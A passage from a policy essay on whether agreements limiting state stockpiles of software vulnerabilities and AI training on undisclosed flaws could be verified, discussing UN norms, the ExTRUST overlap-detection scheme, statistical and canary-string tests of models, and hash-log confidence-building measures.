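The 2021 explanation is harder to satisfy, because an agency that keeps a flaw secret for years does not help to fix it quickly. The American process includes departments with competing interests, which makes it more impartial than a decision by the NSA alone, although the NSA runs the secretariat. China has published no comparable procedure. The 2021 report recommends that countries' emergency response teams help one another, and China's ban on sharing undisclosed flaws with most overseas organisations makes this harder.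 Beijing could reply that the report allows each country's disclosure process to follow its domestic law.

China may have a greater problem with another UN norm, 13(k), which is that states should not use their emergency response teams for malicious international activity. China's national team runs a vulnerability database whose listed recipients include an office of the intelligence ministry. If the ministry's hackers used reports from the database in attacks, other states could argue that China had broken the norm, but nobody has publicly traced a report from the database through the ministry to an attack.

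These norms are too vague to verify. The word "encourage" sets no deadline or quantity, so an inspector would have nothing to measure. A verifiable agreement would need more specific commitments.

### A promise to report flaws within a fixed time

Suppose two states promise to tell the vendor about every flaw within 90 days of finding or buying it. Vendors would know which reports arrived and when, but nobody outside a government would know about the flaws it never reported. Evidence of a broken promise would have to come from a leak, or from an attack that showed the state had held the flaw for more than 90 days. EternalBlue would have been such a case, since the NSA had used the exploit for years before warning Microsoft about the flaw.

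A state that secretly kept many flaws would be more likely to be caught than one that kept a few. If each flaw had a 5% chance per year of exposing the state, the chance of exposure within a year would be 23% with five flaws and 87% with 40. The 5% is hypothetical, and the chance would be much lower for flaws saved for a war, because unused flaws leave no traces in other people's networks.

A state could also exploit gaps in the promise. It could say it was still checking whether a flaw was real, or leave the flaw with a contractor. It could also buy the use of a tool without learning how the tool works, as the FBI did in 2016.

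Only an inspection of a state's stockpile of secret vulnerabilities could show whether it was complying with a limit, but the inspection would also reveal those vulnerabilities. Unlike counting missiles, which leaves them as useful as before, reading a description of a vulnerability could allow an inspector to exploit it or have it fixed. A state that agreed to inspections would therefore have a strong reason to move its best vulnerabilities elsewhere first.

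### A promise not to train AI on undisclosed flaws

A state would give up little by making this promise, because it could wait until the flaws were public and then legally train on the reports. It would lose only the chance to train on flaws it never intended to disclose.

Outsiders could test a released model, or learn about its training from a technical paper or a leak. Monitoring computing power would not work here, although proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly rely on it because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Fine-tuning on a few thousand vulnerability reports takes far less computing power than building a model, and a data centre uses about as much electricity whether its training data are secret or public.

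A state that had promised not to train a model on secret vulnerability reports could cheat by rewriting the reports as "artificial" training tasks. It could also keep the reports out of training but let the model search them while it worked. This would not technically break the promise and would still give the state some of the benefit, so a useful agreement would have to cover the model's access to reports as well as its training.

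To check the training directly, inspectors would need to see the data, including the secret vulnerabilities. They would also learn how the developer prepared the data and trained the model, which companies protect as trade secrets.

### A promise not to use AI in certain operations

States might instead promise not to use AI for attacks on hospitals or power grids. Investigators could usually see the damage from such an attack, but they might not be able to tell whether AI was involved. They could look for unusual speed or AI-written code. If the attackers used a commercial service, the company's records could help, as they did when Anthropic identified a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to search for vulnerabilities. A state that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such records.

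A government could evade this promise by having an officer approve each step and calling the operation human-run. It could also use a rival's open-weight model to mislead investigators. To disprove an accusation, a government would have to show its operational logs, which would reveal its targets and methods.

It would be easier to ban attacks regardless of the tools used. UN norm 13(f) already says that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Research by Helene Pleil and colleagues supports this approach, and Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports her suggestion that agreements define and punish certain uses of cyber tools instead of controlling the tools. Investigators would still have to identify the attacker, but they would not have to prove that AI was involved. However, this approach would not restrict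 spying or the stockpiling of flaws.

### How ExTRUST compares secret stockpiles

Two states may hold the same flaw without knowing it. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, designed a system that finds such overlaps without showing either state the rest of the other's list. It uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result from secret inputs while learning nothing except the result. The system works as follows:

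1. Each state describes its flaws in a fixed format that gives the product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function. A hash function turns each description into a 256-bit number. Identical descriptions always produce the same number.
2. The states set a common list length. Each fills its spare places with random numbers, which hides how many flaws it has.
3. For each entry, the state adds two random keys, one meaning "shared" and the other "not shared".
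4. The states' computers jointly sort the hidden entries and compare neighbours. They release the "shared" keys for entries that match and the "not shared" keys for the rest.
5. All the states see the released keys in shuffled order, but each recognises only its own.

Suppose State A has three flaws, State B has two, and they set the list length at four. A adds one random number and B adds two. The mail server flaw is on both lists.

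| Flaw | On A's list | On B's list | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server, function that reads headers | Yes | Yes | B has it too | A has it too |
| Router, function that checks passwords | Yes | No | B did not enter it | Nothing |
| Phone browser, function that draws images | Yes | No | B did not enter it | Nothing |
| Factory controller, function that reads commands | No | Yes | Nothing | A did not enter it |

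With three or more states, each would learn that another state had the flaw, but not which one. The designers also describe a version that reports a match only if particular states, such as China and the United States, both hold the flaw.

Computing time is not the main obstacle. Reinhold and colleagues estimate that a comparison among five states with up to 500 entries each would take about 31 minutes. With 15 states and 1,000 entries each, it would take about eight hours.

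ExTRUST does not force states to disclose a shared flaw, but its designers expect that they often will, because a flaw that a rival knows is an unreliable weapon and a danger at home. The two-state model used earlier for retention supports this expectation. In its first example, a state unsure whether its rival had a flaw would keep the flaw secret if it was worth more than $7 million a year. If the state learned that the rival had it, the threshold would rise to $34 million.

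But if the state learned that the rival did not have the flaw, the threshold would fall to $4 million, and the state would keep a flaw worth $5 million that it would otherwise have disclosed. ExTRUST could therefore remove shared flaws from stockpiles while encouraging states to keep more of the flaws that only they hold.

### Mismatched, missing and false entries

Two experts may describe the same flaw differently. For the mail server, A might name the function that lacks a check, while B names the function where the program crashes. The two hashes would then differ, and the system would miss the match. A state that studied the program without its source code might not know the functions' original names.

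False matches are also possible, because two different flaws of the same type in one function would get the same description. A state might then disclose a flaw that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues would rather miss some matches than report false ones, since false matches would drive states away. They recommend testing whether experts working separately produce the same descriptions.

States can also leave out their most valuable vulnerabilities. ExTRUST uses random numbers to hide the length of each state's list, and these also hide omissions, so it cannot verify a promise to declare everything. It is useful mainly to states that already want to get rid of vulnerabilities they have in common.

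A dishonest state could also enter guesses, because the computation cannot verify that the state knows of the flaw it describes. A match would show the state which function to search for the rival's flaw. An open-source program with 20,000 functions and ten plausible types of weakness would allow 200,000 guesses, which would take 200 comparisons to test at 1,000 guesses each. Because states cannot withdraw earlier entries, the guessing state's list would have to grow with every comparison, which should make others suspicious. A few well-chosen guesses would be much harder to notice.

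An early prototype of ExTRUST had a worse version of this problem. It stored the hashes on a blockchain that every participant could copy, so a state could test billions of guesses on its own computers without anyone else knowing. The final design prevents this by requiring the other participants to cooperate in each comparison.

### Testing a model for secret training data

Testers might be able to tell from a model's behaviour that it was trained on secret reports. They could test how many flaws it finds among those published after its training ended, which it could not have learned about from public sources. A high score would be suspicious for a weak model, but a strong model could find the same flaws without having seen secret reports.

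Comparing a model's results on flaws published before and after its training doesn't solve this. If the model does equally well on both, it may have seen secret reports about the later flaws, or it may have relied on skill throughout. If it does worse on the later flaws, it may have memorised the earlier ones, or the later ones may be harder.

A better test would add a second model with similar general skill and separate flaws that a government probably received early from those it probably did not. The table shows hypothetical results for flaws published after both models finished training.

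| Model | Flaws found in Chinese vendors' products | Flaws found in other products | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Comparison model | 27% | 24% | 3 points |

The suspected model has an extra advantage of 12 points on Chinese products. If the four results are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five with 100 flaws in each group, and less than one time in 100 with 400 in each group.

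Even a clear gap would have innocent explanations. A Chinese developer may train on more Chinese code and technical documents, which would help its model with Chinese products. An open-source project may publish a fix weeks before anyone issues a CVE record, so a flaw that looks new might already have been public. Testers also rely on the developer to tell them when training ended.

A hidden marker would be stronger evidence that a model was trained on a vendor's report. The vendor could include a long random string in the example exploit it sends to the ministry and show that string to nobody else. If a later model could complete the string from its first few characters, skill would not explain it, though the vendor would still have to rule out a leak of the report to the public internet. Failure to complete the string would prove little, since a model may not memorise something it saw once,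 and the ministry could remove the string before training.

All these tests require access to the model, so they could not cover one that the intelligence ministry kept to itself.

### The case against cyber arms control

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives four reasons why traditional arms control does not work in cyberspace. States cannot easily compare their strength, because nobody can count weapons that are code and can be endlessly recreated. The technology changes too fast for negotiators to predict its military effects. Nobody can monitor compliance without intrusive access. Enforcement is also difficult.

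They argue that a state can develop malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. No government would allow that, and the inspectors could learn enough to attack those networks. Spying is the usual alternative. During the Cold War, the superpowers used satellites to check on each other's nuclear forces without touching them. The cyber equivalent is to break into the other side's networks, but the victim might mistake that for preparation for an attack, which could cause the kind of crisis the agreement was supposed to prevent.

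A state that detected a breach would still have to persuade the other parties that it had happened and choose a proportionate punishment, possibly long after the event. If it caught a rival holding a two-year-old flaw, for example, it might have to reveal its own spying to show how it knew.

AI makes some of these problems worse. A limit on the number of secret flaws would mean little if a state could destroy its stockpile for an inspector and then use AI to find new flaws within days. But AI also makes measurement easier. Borghard and Lonergan thought skill was easier to measure than weapons but hard to limit by agreement. An AI model's skill is easier still to measure, because anyone with access can run the model on a fixed test, as British and American government institutes have done with Chinese models. A state could also share test results for a private model without revealing any flaws,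 although the other side would need assurance that the state had tested its best model.

### Replies and partial measures

Defenders of cyber arms control cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* notes that monitoring a country as large as the Soviet Union also once looked daunting. Better sensors helped, but only after negotiators designed agreements around what those sensors could detect. *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* similarly argues that the history of arms control suggests all of the obstacles can be overcome.

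The comparison supports limits on things outsiders can observe. It offers less support for limits on secret stockpiles, because aircraft can detect radiation from a nuclear test from far away, but an unused software flaw gives off no signal.

Borghard and Lonergan favour more modest cooperation. *Confidence Building Measures*, which they published later the same year, proposes steps that could reassure adversaries when arms control seems out of reach. Several of these could make a promise about secret vulnerabilities partly verifiable.

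Time-stamped records could show how long a government keeps flaws secret. For each flaw, the government would combine its report with a long random number, hash the result and post only the hash in a public log. When it later disclosed the flaw, it would release the report and the random number, and anyone could confirm that they matched the hash. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the report's contents, as they could with the ExTRUST prototype.

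Suppose a government with a 90-day limit logs 100 flaws in January and has disclosed 80 by the end of April. Everyone would know that 20 were overdue, but not which products they affected. The drawback for the government is that rivals would learn how many flaws it finds. The log would not reveal flaws that the government never entered, but if one turned up in a leak or an attack, its absence from the log would be evidence of cheating.

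Outside auditors could look for flaws missing from an agency's log by checking the log against a random sample of flaws recorded in the agency's files. If 5% of the recorded flaws were missing from the log, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The agency would have to trust the auditors with secrets, so they would probably be citizens of its own country, and a rival government might not believe them. The auditors also could not sample files that the agency didn't show them.

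Auditors could check AI training in a similar way. A developer would log a hash of each training dataset. After the vulnerabilities became public, auditors could search the datasets for reports of them that the developer had used too early. They would miss datasets that the developer never logged and vulnerabilities that never became public.

Publishing counts of flaws would be the least intrusive measure. The American figures for 2023 included the number of flaws disclosed but not the number retained. If the government also published the number retained and the ages of those flaws, outsiders who trusted the figures could see whether the stockpile was growing. Vendors could help check the number disclosed by publishing how many reports they received from each government. If a government said it had disclosed 40 flaws but vendors had received only 15 reports, it would have to explain the difference.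 Microsoft, Apple and Google could start publishing these counts without waiting for a treaty.
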